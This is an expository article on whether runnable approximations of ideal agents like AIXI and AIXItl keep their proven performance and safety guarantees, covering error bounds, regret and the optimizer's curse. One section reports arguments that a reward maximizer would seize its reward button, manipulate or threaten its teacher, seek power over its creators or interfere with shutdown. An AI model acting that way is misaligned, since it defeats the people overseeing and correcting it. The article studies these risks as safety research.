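# When tractable approximations of an ideal agent keep or lose its safety properties

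## Ideal agents, tractable versions and safety properties

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a decision-maker defined by what it would compute without limits on time or memory. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build such an agent, but its definition is short and exact, so mathematicians can prove things about it and related agents. Some of these proofs concern safety. For example, mathematicians have proved that an agent of a given design will let people switch it off, or will not be the first to try something its supervisors would avoid.

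A machine that engineers can run has to compute something simpler than the ideal agent does. Its choices may match the ideal agent's nearly all the time and still violate a safety property proved for the ideal agent, since one wrong choice can be enough. Computer scientists call a calculation tractable if it can be done with realistic resources, which usually means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, an algorithm that needs $n^3$ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs $2^n$ takes about $10^{30}$.

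### The loop and the model class

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent's situation as a loop. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward, which is a number. A chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history, and an environment is a rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of $m$ cycles.

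*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses a more general setting than most work on reinforcement learning, where researchers tend to assume that what happens next depends only on the latest observation and action. It drops that assumption and also allows traps, which are situations from which no later action can recover. The setting still places the agent outside its environment, which it can affect only through its actions. This suits a chess program better than a robot whose computer somebody can unplug.

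If the agent knew its environment, it could find the best policy by calculation alone, however long that took. Because it does not, it starts with a model class, the set of hypotheses about the world that it considers, and gives each one a prior probability. After every cycle, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what just happened, then rescales the results to sum to one to get the posterior. The agent forecasts by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the usual theorems assume that the true environment is in the class.

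AIXI's class is about as large as a class of computer programs can be. Its prior, called the universal prior, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. It is defined relative to a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. A program of $n$ bits gets the weight $2^{-n}$, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a coin for every bit. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start with more weight, but every program that fits the evidence keeps some.

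### AIXI's choice of action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that output exactly the given observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when the universal computer $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The length of $q$ in bits is $\ell(q)$. The square brackets contain the reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating symbols on the left represent planning. Each $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, and each $\max$ picks the best action given what it has returned by then. AIXI takes the first action of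 the best plan, observes the result and calculates again.

Suppose there are only two programs, two buttons and ten cycles. Program A is 3 bits long and describes a world where the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Program B is 5 bits long and swaps the rewards. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. (The formula skips the rescaling, which multiplies every total by the same number and so doesn't change which action is best.) If AIXI presses left first, with probability 0.8 it gets the reward and keeps pressing left, for a total of 10. With probability 0.2 it gets nothing, which rules out A, and it switches to the right button for the remaining nine cycles. The expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. Starting on the right gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.2, so AIXI presses left.

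Suppose now that the first press determines all rewards, with the correct choice giving 1 in every cycle from then on and the wrong one giving 0 forever. Leike uses a similar pair of environments, labelled "heaven" and "hell". Pressing left has value 8 and pressing right has value 2, so the agent still presses left. If B is the true world, the posterior puts all its probability on B after one cycle, but the agent can't use this knowledge because its reward stays at 0 whatever it does.

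The usual measure of such a loss is regret, the reward an agent loses over time compared with a chosen benchmark policy. If B is true and the benchmark is the policy that presses right from the start, the regret in the forgiving version is 1, however long the agent lives. In the version with the trap, it is 10 after ten cycles and 1,000 after a thousand. A different first choice would cause the loss in world A instead, so no agent can keep its regret low in every environment that contains traps.

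### Why no computer can run it

The first problem is the sum over programs, because some programs run for ever without printing the next symbol, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. A computer could run every program side by side and add a program's weight whenever its output matched the history. The running total would rise towards the right value, but no one could tell at any stage how much was still missing.

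Leike gives a short argument that no algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. Suppose one could. Then a program could use it to print, at each step, whichever bit the prior makes less likely. The prior's probability for the first $t$ bits of this sequence would be at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. But because a program of fixed length prints the sequence, the prior must give those bits at least some fixed positive probability, however large $t$ becomes. These two bounds contradict each other once $t$ is large enough.

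Choosing actions makes the computability problem slightly worse. Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although Hutter's 2012 overview describes it that way. A problem is limit-computable if some program's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer, even if nothing signals that they have settled. When two actions have exactly the same value, either is optimal, but no such program can always determine whether they are exactly tied. Versions of AIXI that only have to be epsilon-optimal, meaning within a small amount epsilon of the best achievable expected return, avoid this difficulty and are limit-computable. They are still far from tractable, because nobody can say how long the guesses will take to settle.

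### Guarantees about prediction and reward

Here, a guarantee is a proved statement about an agent's behaviour, together with the assumptions it needs. AIXI's own guarantees are about performance. The main one, stated in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), is that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

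The guarantees about prediction are stronger. Theorists state them using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so swapping the distributions can change the answer. In the button example, the agent's forecast gives probability 0.2 to the left button paying nothing. If B is true, that outcome is certain, and the divergence of the truth from the forecast is $\log_2(1/0.2)$, about 2.3 bits. In the opposite order it is infinite, because the forecast gives probability 0.8 to an outcome that cannot happen if B is true.

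The agent's forecasts can also lose at most those 2.3 bits in total relative to the true hypothesis, however long the agent runs, because its mixture always assigns the observations at least 0.2 times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns them. By the same reasoning, if a program of $n$ bits generates the world, the universal prior's total divergence over all time is at most $n$ bits.

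An agent can forecast well along the path it takes and still learn little about the paths it avoids. Leike used this gap to show that the guarantee about reward can mean very little. The choice of universal computer determines which programs are short, so a perverse choice can give a large weight to worlds in which any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows that policy as long as the policy yields a little reward. In one of Leike's examples, the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, so AIXI does worse than random guessing while remaining optimal under its own prior.

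*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the old conjecture that AIXI always ends up acting optimally as refuted, and points to extra exploration as the remedy. But exploration is dangerous where there are traps, because an agent that is sure to find the best policy in the long run has to try everything eventually, including the things that destroy it. Adding exploration to restore a performance guarantee can therefore remove a reason to think the agent is safe.

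### Why a reward maximizer is not thereby safe

A safety property is a guarantee that limits harm or keeps the agent open to correction. AIXI's definition provides no such guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of programmers who press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like, hoping it will work out what they want. But AIXI maximizes reward, and it would get more by seizing control of the button (wireheading) than by pleasing the programmers.

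Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, explain why more training data would not solve this problem. An agent can hypothesize that reward follows from the good state of the world that the programmers had in mind, or from the sending of the reward signal itself. As long as the signal is accurate, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so updating cannot eliminate the second. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, add that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

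These are arguments about what a reward maximizer would do in a world like ours, not theorems about AIXI under every prior. In a 2012 overview, Hutter listed manipulating or threatening a teacher among AIXI's possible behaviours, but guessed that it would probably not hack its own reward system because an early death would deprive it of later reward. That guess assumes the hack would be fatal, and a capable agent would look for one that was not. Assurance requires a theorem that the agent will behave well, which the theorems about AIXI's reward do not provide.

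Theorists therefore prove most safety properties for modified ideal agents. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the reward as evidence about what the agent should value, and constrains the agent's actions to remove its incentive to wirehead. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) keeps the reward but changes the prior, so that the agent considers a very large loss possible even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to good rewards, trying something new can gain it little and might bring that loss. When the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor.

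Ebtekar and Cohen prove two separate theorems about this agent. The performance theorem shows that the agent's average regret against its best mentor shrinks towards zero. The safety theorem shows that if a sufficiently short program could detect an event in the history, the agent's own reward-seeking policy will not bring that event about before a mentor has done so. A runnable version might keep the first property and lose the second, for instance by overestimating its expected value at the one moment when it should have called the mentor.

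### Cutting the calculation down or changing the standard

There are two broad ways to turn an ideal agent into one that can run. The first, brute-force approximation, keeps the ideal calculation but limits time, program length, the number of hypotheses or the number of samples. The standard example is Hutter's AIXItl, which caps both program length and running time. In the button example, a cap of four bits would exclude program B, leaving an agent in B's world with no true hypothesis. Raising the cap brings B back, and in general more computing power moves such an agent closer to the ideal. However, Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for only linear gains.

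The alternative is to replace the standard that the ideal agent meets with a weaker one that a limited agent can meet. The economist Herbert Simon made the classic case for this in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he observed that perfect play in chess would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and proposed that a decision-maker instead look for an option that meets a preset threshold.

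Beliefs raise the same problem. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply fully with probability theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Logical induction relaxes this requirement. It is a theory of how to assign reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

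Whether a tractable version approximates the ideal agent by brute force or adopts a weaker standard affects how to check a guarantee. With a brute-force approximation, one can check how far the agent's probabilities or values are from the ideal ones and whether the proof still holds with that error. After a change of standard, there may be no ideal quantity to compare with, and the property needs a new proof from the weaker standard. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since asking for an epsilon-optimal policy both tolerates an error and lowers the standard.

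Hardness theorems often appear in the same discussions as the two kinds of approximation, but they are neither kind. For example, a Nash equilibrium, the standard form of equilibrium, is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Finding one is PPAD-hard, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every game would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in the class PPAD, which computer scientists doubt is possible. A hardness theorem is a reason to think that exact calculation will not scale and that something has to replace it, but it is not a method anyone can run, and it leaves open what the replacement should be.

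Anyone with a proof about an ideal agent and a design for a runnable one has to work out whether that particular approximation keeps, weakens or loses the guarantee.

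## How to state a guarantee so that its tolerance for error can be checked

A proof about an ideal agent usually assumes that every probability and value is exactly right. To apply it to a machine that makes errors, we need to show that if the error in a named quantity stays within a stated limit, a named harm happens no more often than a stated rate. Nobody can test the claim that an agent's values are "close to the ideal ones". But if the claim is that the agent loses at most 2 units of reward when every value estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, somebody can try to measure the error and decide whether 2 units is too much.

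How hard it is to produce such a version depends on the logical form of the original statement.

### Five forms of guarantee

The easiest form to work with is a bound that already contains an error term, such as epsilon-optimality. An approximation adds its own error to epsilon, and we can check whether the total is acceptable. But such a bound can permit serious harm if it measures only the agent's return. Suppose that return lies between 0 and 1 and the agent is epsilon-optimal with epsilon equal to 0.01. If poisoning a town's water would reduce the agent's return by only 0.005, the agent could do it and still satisfy the guarantee, because the harm to the town barely affects the return.

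*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) points out that discounting can have the same effect. A discounted agent multiplies a reward by a number γ below 1 for each step it has to wait. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ is 0.9, the goal is worth $0.9^{50}$ at the start, or about 0.005. A policy that never reaches the goal is therefore within 0.01 of optimal, and so is an otherwise optimal policy that causes a disaster with a reward of −1 50 steps from now.

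An exact equality has no tolerance for error. Suppose a designer makes an agent expect the same return whether or not people switch it off, so that it has no reason to interfere. An error of a billionth in either value breaks the tie, and an agent that always picks the higher value will either interfere every time or cause its own shutdown every time. A strict preference is more robust, provided that the proof gives its size. If allowing shutdown is worth $m$ more than resisting it, and each of the two estimates is wrong by less than $m/2$, the agent still ranks them correctly. Many proofs show only that $m$ is positive. An example is the proof that the robot in the off-switch game prefers to let a person switch it off while it is unsure what the person wants. Someone still has to calculate $m$ for the case at hand.

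A statement about the limit, such as "average regret shrinks towards zero", does not constrain any finite stretch of time. An agent that loses 1 unit on each of its first thousand steps and nothing afterwards satisfies it. A checkable guarantee needs a rate. For instance, if total regret after $t$ steps is at most $10\sqrt{t}$, average regret is at most 0.1 after 10,000 steps. The limit-computable versions of AIXI have no such rate. An approximation that loses a further 0.001 at every step also changes the limit itself, since average regret may then settle at 0.001 instead of zero, which is probably fine for performance.

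Other guarantees compare the agent with a class of rivals, which in Ebtekar and Cohen's performance theorem are the agent's mentors. An approximation can change which rivals are in the class as well as the size of the gap between them and the agent. If a runnable version has room for only three of ten mentors, the theorem may still be true of it even though the only careful mentor was left out. Guarantees about equilibrium have a related weakness, because an error in one player's strategy can change which strategies are best for everyone else.

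### How errors in values grow

Errors can enter through an agent's values, its probabilities, its policy or its model class. Singh and Yee's theorem is a good example to follow for errors in values because it is short and every step is explicit.

The agent has an estimate of how much discounted reward it could get from each state, and the estimate is wrong by at most ε in every state. It acts greedily, which means that it picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Take the state where this policy loses the most, and call the loss $L$. There, the greedy action looked at least as good as the best one. The estimate may have been ε too high for the greedy action and ε too low for the best action, and both errors count γ times because they concern the next state. The greedy action is therefore worse by at most 2γε. Afterwards the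 agent is in some other state, where it again loses at most $L$, discounted by γ. So $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives

$$L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1.98. The agent loses at most 0.0198 in a single step, and dividing by 1 − γ multiplies that by 100. Whether 1.98 is a lot depends on the scale of the rewards. An agent that can earn up to 1 at every step has a maximum return of 100, so it loses at most about 2% of that maximum. If the whole return lies between 0 and 1, the bound is useless, because no agent could lose more than 1 anyway.

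*Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) gives the same formula and describes it as quite likely loose. It will be loose in most problems, but some reach it exactly. For example, suppose a robot is in a room where staying incurs a penalty of 0.0198 per step. It could move without penalty to a second room where it would incur no further penalties, so the true value of either room is 0. If the robot overestimates the value of the first room by 0.01 and underestimates that of the second by 0.01, staying and leaving look equally good. A robot that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever, for a total discounted penalty of 1.98.

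In practice, ε cannot be measured directly, because it is the distance from optimal values that nobody knows. Singh and Yee get round this with an older result by Porteus. One recalculates every state's value once, using the current estimates for the states that follow, and notes the largest change, δ. ε is then at most δ/(1 − γ). If the largest change is 0.01, ε could be as large as 1, and the bound on the loss rises to 198, about twice the most reward the agent could collect in its lifetime. A different argument, which compares the estimate separately with the optimal values and with the greedy policy's values, gives a bound of 2δ/(1 − γ), or 2. The agent and the measurement are the same in both cases, so when a bound is too large to be useful, it is worth looking for a better proof before concluding that the agent is at fault.

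### Errors in probabilities, policies and model classes

Suppose an ideal agent never causes a disaster, and a runnable version acts differently from it with probability at most 0.001 at each step. Adding these probabilities over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 1 on the chance of disaster, which is no information. If the 0.001 limit holds whatever has happened so far, multiplying gives a slightly better bound. The chance that the two agents act the same at every step is at least $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the chance of disaster is at most about 63%. Over 10,000 steps, even this bound rises above 99.99%. To guarantee a risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the error probability per step has to be at most about 0.00001.

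The same arithmetic applies if the error is in the agent's forecasts and no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.001 at any step. But for rare events, a bound on the ratio of the forecast probability to the true one is much more useful than a bound on their difference. The agent with two buttons never gave an event less than 0.2 times its true probability. If such an agent puts the chance of a disaster under its current policy at one in a million, the true chance is at most five in a million, however many steps the forecast covers. If the only guarantee were that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.001, the true chance could be about one in a thousand.

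That factor of five is 1 divided by the weight of the true hypothesis. The factor grows without limit as the weight falls towards zero. If the model class leaves out the true hypothesis, no factor works and the guarantee doesn't apply at all.

A weaker guarantee still holds if the class contains a hypothesis close to the truth. The agent's forecasts then lose at most a fixed number of bits for finding that hypothesis, plus the KL divergence of the truth from it at every step. If that divergence is 0.01 bits per step, it adds up to 10 bits after 1,000 steps and 10,000 bits after a million. Reasons to believe that the class contains such a hypothesis have to come from outside the agent, because its posterior probabilities sum to one over the hypotheses it has even if all of them are bad.

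### The optimizer's curse

Singh and Yee's bound requires the error to be small in every state, but engineers more often know the average error. The average is a poor guide when an agent picks the option with the highest estimate, because high estimates tend to be overestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives an example with three options, all truly worth 0. The estimates are right on average, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. This average rises to 1.54 standard deviations with ten options and about 2.5 with 100, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. It grows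 slowly after that, to about 6.4 for ten billion options.

The general result doesn't require normally distributed errors. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, and its true value is no higher than that option's true value. The overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the average overestimate is at least zero.

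Equal options are the worst case. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some faulty figures for unequal options. When three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22), and the decision-maker finds the best option 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. Errors shared by all the options also matter less, because raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change the choice.

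If the options really are equal, choosing the wrong one does no harm, but overestimating its value does if a safety mechanism relies on the estimate. Suppose a runnable version of Ebtekar and Cohen's agent should call a mentor when its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. It compares 100 plans, each truly worth −1.5, using estimates with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best plan will appear to be worth about −0.25, so the agent will proceed without calling the mentor.

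Judged by its own beliefs, an ideal Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, because it has already combined all its evidence with its prior, so the expected value it assigns to the chosen plan needs no further correction. Smith and Winkler would have the limited decision-maker do something similar, by treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior, which usually lowers the highest estimates. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. If they are wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

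### Robustness to scaling down

*Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018) introduced the term "robust to scaling down" for AI systems whose safety does not depend on their being sufficiently capable. Garrabrant's example of a failure is a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on that. If its predictions are perfect, it does nothing that the predicted people would reject, but if they are worse, the errors can multiply as the system combines many predicted people, until it is pursuing something close to a random goal. If a plan depends on 20 predictions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36%.

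Garrabrant doesn't expect a system to keep working as its abilities shrink, and asks only that it fail gracefully. For a guarantee with an error term, this depends on what happens when the error is just above zero. The loss in Singh and Yee's bound is proportional to ε, which is graceful in form, although with γ = 0.99 each unit of error can reduce reward by 198 units. The agent that was exactly indifferent to shutdown jumps from perfect behaviour to the worst kind at the first error, however tiny. In a comment on the post, Adam Shimi reduced the test to whether the proposal would "only work in the limit of optimality".

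The same post describes robustness to relative scale, which a system lacks if its safety depends on its parts being about equally powerful. When one part generates plans and another checks them for problems, a stronger generator may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This matters for approximations because a cut in computing power seldom weakens every part equally. A designer may have enough computing power for a thorough search but only a rough evaluation of what it finds.

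### Whether closer to the ideal is always better

An approximation can become less safe as it gets closer to the ideal. Suppose an agent has one safe plan, truly worth 1, which it values correctly. It can also search for risky plans, each truly worth 0, which it values with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. If it looks at three risky plans, there is a 40% chance that at least one seems better than the safe plan. With ten, the chance is 82%, and with 100 the agent is practically certain to abandon the safe plan. An ideal agent would search through every plan and value each one exactly. This agent's choices get steadily worse because it searches more plans without valuing them more accurately.

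Economists study this kind of problem in the theory of the second best. Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 theorem, quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), states that if a constraint prevents an economy from meeting one of the conditions for an optimum, the other conditions are in general no longer desirable, even where the economy could meet them. For example, one condition is that prices equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A polluting monopolist charges more than this, so it sells less and pollutes less. Forcing its price down to marginal cost would meet this condition but may leave people worse off, because pollution would rise. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, separates the mathematics from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of moral and political principles.

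The theorem shows only that partial improvements can't be assumed to help, not that they usually do harm. Studies of human reasoning contain cases of both. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad notes that more effort often improves accuracy, but that simple rules sometimes beat complex ones, which can fit the noise in past data.

"Closer" also needs a definition. An ideal agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, but a limited agent's may not be. For example, a program might give probability 0.9 to "this plan is safe" and 0.3 to "this plan is not safe". Incoherence can be measured by betting losses or by the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities. In this example, someone who pays 0.90 and 0.30 for two bets, each returning 1 if its statement is true, spends 1.20 and gets back 1, a loss of 0.20. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring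 the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares both types of measure and favours a particular betting measure together with a distance that corresponds to it.

The choice of distance can change what the agent does. The nearest coherent pair is 0.8 and 0.2 by squared distance, but 0.75 and 0.25 by KL divergence in the form that allows for totals other than 1. Every pair from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 is equally near by the sum of absolute differences. A rule that approves the plan when its probability of being safe is at least 0.78 would approve it after the squared-distance correction and block it after the KL correction.

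Glauber De Bona and Staffel later proved that, for many measures of accuracy, moving straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities improves accuracy whatever the truth is, provided the distance matches the measure of accuracy. With squared error as the measure, moving to 0.8 and 0.2 reduces the program's total error from 0.10 to 0.08 if the plan is safe, and from 1.30 to 1.28 if it isn't. If the plan is safe, moving to 0.75 and 0.25 instead increases the error to 0.125, and moving to 0.5 and 0.5 increases it to 0.50, though both pairs are also coherent. The guarantee therefore covers only moves straight towards the nearest coherent probabilities, and a program that becomes coherent in another way may end up with worse forecasts than it had.

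These measurements depend on being able to tell which parts of a machine are its probabilities and values. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz argues that an imperfect agent's behaviour often doesn't settle this, and that theorists go wrong by taking the ideal model too literally. In her example, a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles, but switches to the Xi'an noodles on learning that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which the diner likes less than the Xi'an ones. On one model, the diner has fixed preferences but sees them only through noisy samples, and the extra dish gave a hint about what they were. On another, the preferences are the tendencies to produce those samples, and they changed with the menu. The two models have the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but the diner's preferences are consistent only on the first.

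Aronowitz writes about human minds, but the same difficulty can arise in a safety proof. A theorem might require an agent to assign equal utility to being switched off and being left on. If the runnable agent samples its utilities with noise, an engineer could compare the underlying distributions and find them equal, or compare the samples used in each decision and find them almost always unequal. Restating the guarantee in terms of actions, for example as a limit on how often the agent blocks the switch, is safer because people can count actions without first deciding which part of the machine is its utility.

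## Bounding time and program length: AIXItl

The $t$ and $l$ in the name of Hutter's AIXItl stand for its limits on time and program length. A computer could run it in principle, but far too slowly to be useful. Hutter proved an optimality theorem for it, though the theorem covers less than most summaries suggest.

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no algorithm computes AIXI's choices, whichever universal computer defines the prior. As with Solomonoff's prior, the proof assumes that such a program exists and uses it to construct a case where it fails. Another program could use its predictions to simulate an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent makes the predicted choices and 1 forever after the first departure from them. While AIXI makes the predicted choices, it learns to expect a reward close to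 0. But this environment fits every observation, so its weight never falls below its initial value, say 0.001, and departing is always worth at least 0.001 of the maximum reward. AIXI must therefore eventually depart from the predicted choices, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes them correctly.

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Whether a given program ever halts is limit-computable, because a computer can guess "no", run the program and switch to "yes" if it halts. But no method of guessing always settles on the right answer when the question is whether a program halts on every possible input.

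Leike and Hutter found that AIXI can be as hard as the second question. Their proof applies to an AIXI with an infinite lifetime and the original definition of value, for some universal computers but not necessarily all. One source of difficulty is exact ties between actions, which stop mattering if the agent only has to be epsilon-optimal. The other is that the original definition of value counts reward only in histories that never end. Leike and Hutter replaced it with one that also counts reward received before a history ends. With both changes, AIXI is limit-computable for every universal computer, but with only the second, it may or may not be.

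Changing the definition of value also changes behaviour. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever without further reward. The original agent chooses the 0.01, while the revised agent chooses the 1. If being switched off counts as the world ending, a theorem about how the original agent treats its off switch would need a new proof for the revised agent, even without any approximation.

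### Limits on hypotheses or on policies

Besides AIXItl, Hutter considered a version of AIXI that keeps a hypothesis only if its program has at most $l$ bits and runs within $t$ steps. People often describe AIXItl this way, but it is a different agent. The two-button example, in which a cap of four bits removed program B, illustrates the restricted version of AIXI, not AIXItl.

Hutter set aside the agent with capped hypotheses because it still has to plan by brute force. With ten actions, ten possible responses from the environment and a horizon of 20 cycles, it has to consider $10^{40}$ possible futures for each hypothesis. In chess, it would match any brute-force search program that runs in time $t$, but such programs play very badly.

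AIXItl limits the length and computation time of policies. Each candidate policy is a complete program for choosing actions, and it can use any shortcut and store results from earlier cycles. The universal prior defines which estimates of future reward are correct. It keeps all its hypotheses, however long or slow, because AIXItl doesn't have to compute with them directly.

### How AIXItl chooses an action

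In each cycle $k$, a candidate program outputs an action and a number $w_k$. The number is an estimate of the reward that the program would collect if it stayed in control from then on. To qualify, a program must never overestimate:

$$w_k \le V_k \quad \text{in every cycle and after every possible history}$$

Here $V_k$ is the program's true expected reward under the universal prior, apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all candidates. The algorithm has four steps:

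1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a limit on the length of proofs. Check whether the string is a proof, in a fixed system of logic, that some program meets the condition. Keep the programs that have a proof.
2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the rest so that a program that takes more than $t$ steps in a cycle stops, with an estimate of 0 and an arbitrary action.
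4. In each cycle, run all the programs on the history and take the action of the one with the highest estimate. Give every program the resulting observation and reward, and repeat this step.

Hutter calls this a "best vote", although a single program determines each action.

One can prove that a number is below $V_k$, even though no computer can calculate $V_k$, because a computer can approach it from below. It runs the hypotheses side by side and adds up the rewards predicted by those that have matched the history so far. If no reward is negative, the total can only rise, so stopping early never gives an overestimate.

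This also protects AIXItl from the optimizer's curse, because the highest of many lower bounds is still a lower bound on the value of the program it came from.

Each cycle of AIXItl takes time of order $2^l t$. If $l$ is 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, there are about $10^{30}$ possible programs. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 billion years per action to run each program for a million steps, and every extra bit of program length doubles that time. The proof search happens only once but takes even longer, about $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, there are about $10^{301}$ strings to check.

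### What the theorem proves

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with every program that has at most $l$ bits, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle and has a proof of at most $l_P$ bits that it never overestimates its own expected reward. In every cycle and after every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any such program. AIXItl needs up to $2^l$ times as long as any of these programs, so the theorem doesn't show that it is the best agent for its own running time.

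A higher estimate also may not lead to more reward. Suppose program A would collect 10 if left in control and estimates 9, so AIXItl takes its first action. The condition forbids only overestimates, so A's estimate can drop to 1 in the next cycle. If program B would collect 2 and estimates 2, AIXItl switches to B and collects 2 instead of 10. Hutter mentions a related problem in which a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started, like a chess player who takes over someone else's game.

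Some good programs never qualify, either because their estimates are correct but unprovable or because the shortest proof is longer than $l_P$. A strong chess program could be rewritten to give an estimate of 0 whenever it can't verify a higher one. The proof would then be easy, but AIXItl would ignore any move with an estimate of 0 whenever another program gave a positive estimate. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, finding good actions is ever completely separate from justifying them, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into the kind of estimate AIXItl needs.

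Leike constructed a prior under which no program can be proved to meet the condition. The universal computer that defines this prior searches in the background for a contradiction in arithmetic. If it found one, it would output an impossible value, and no program could then meet the condition. As long as arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the computer behaves exactly like a normal one. But a proof that any program met the condition would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl finds no valid proofs, whatever its limits. AIXI doesn't rely on proofs, so it doesn't have this problem.

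Hutter expected AIXItl to approach AIXI "in some sense" as all the limits grew. Under Leike's prior it can't, because raising the limits admits nothing new. Leike considers AIXItl needlessly complicated and suggests the simpler option of running the successive guesses of epsilon-optimal AIXI and stopping after a fixed time. This would also be hopelessly slow, but it converges to AIXI as the time limit grows.

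### Which of AIXI's guarantees remain

AIXItl lacks AIXI's guarantee about expected reward and has only the comparison of estimates. It also has no counterpart to the limit on the total error of AIXI's forecasts, because it ranks programs without making forecasts of its own. The agent with capped hypotheses keeps that limit only in worlds whose program is within the caps.

A safety mechanism that depends on a threshold could still work with AIXItl. Suppose an agent should hand control to a mentor whenever its best plan is worth less than some threshold, on a scale where no reward is negative. If its designers use AIXItl's highest estimate in place of the true value, the agent will never miss a handover, because the estimate can't be above the threshold when the true value is below it. But the estimates may be far too low, and the agent would then call the mentor at almost every step, which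 is safe as long as the mentor is safe, but not very useful.

AIXItl does not guarantee other safety properties. It accepts a program on the basis of a proof about the program's reward estimates alone, so a program that does something disastrous for a high reward can qualify as easily as any other.

### When the agent is part of its world

Hutter's theorem assumes that the agent and its environment exchange only actions, observations and rewards, but a physical machine also affects its surroundings in other ways. Suppose a robot that runs AIXItl carries goods worth 1. A trader will swap them for goods worth 100, but only if the first eight registers of the robot's memory contain a simple program that will drop the robot's goods at the next step. AIXItl controls only the register that holds its next action, so it can't write that program, however much time or training it gets, even though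 a robot running a short fixed program instead of AIXItl can make the swap.

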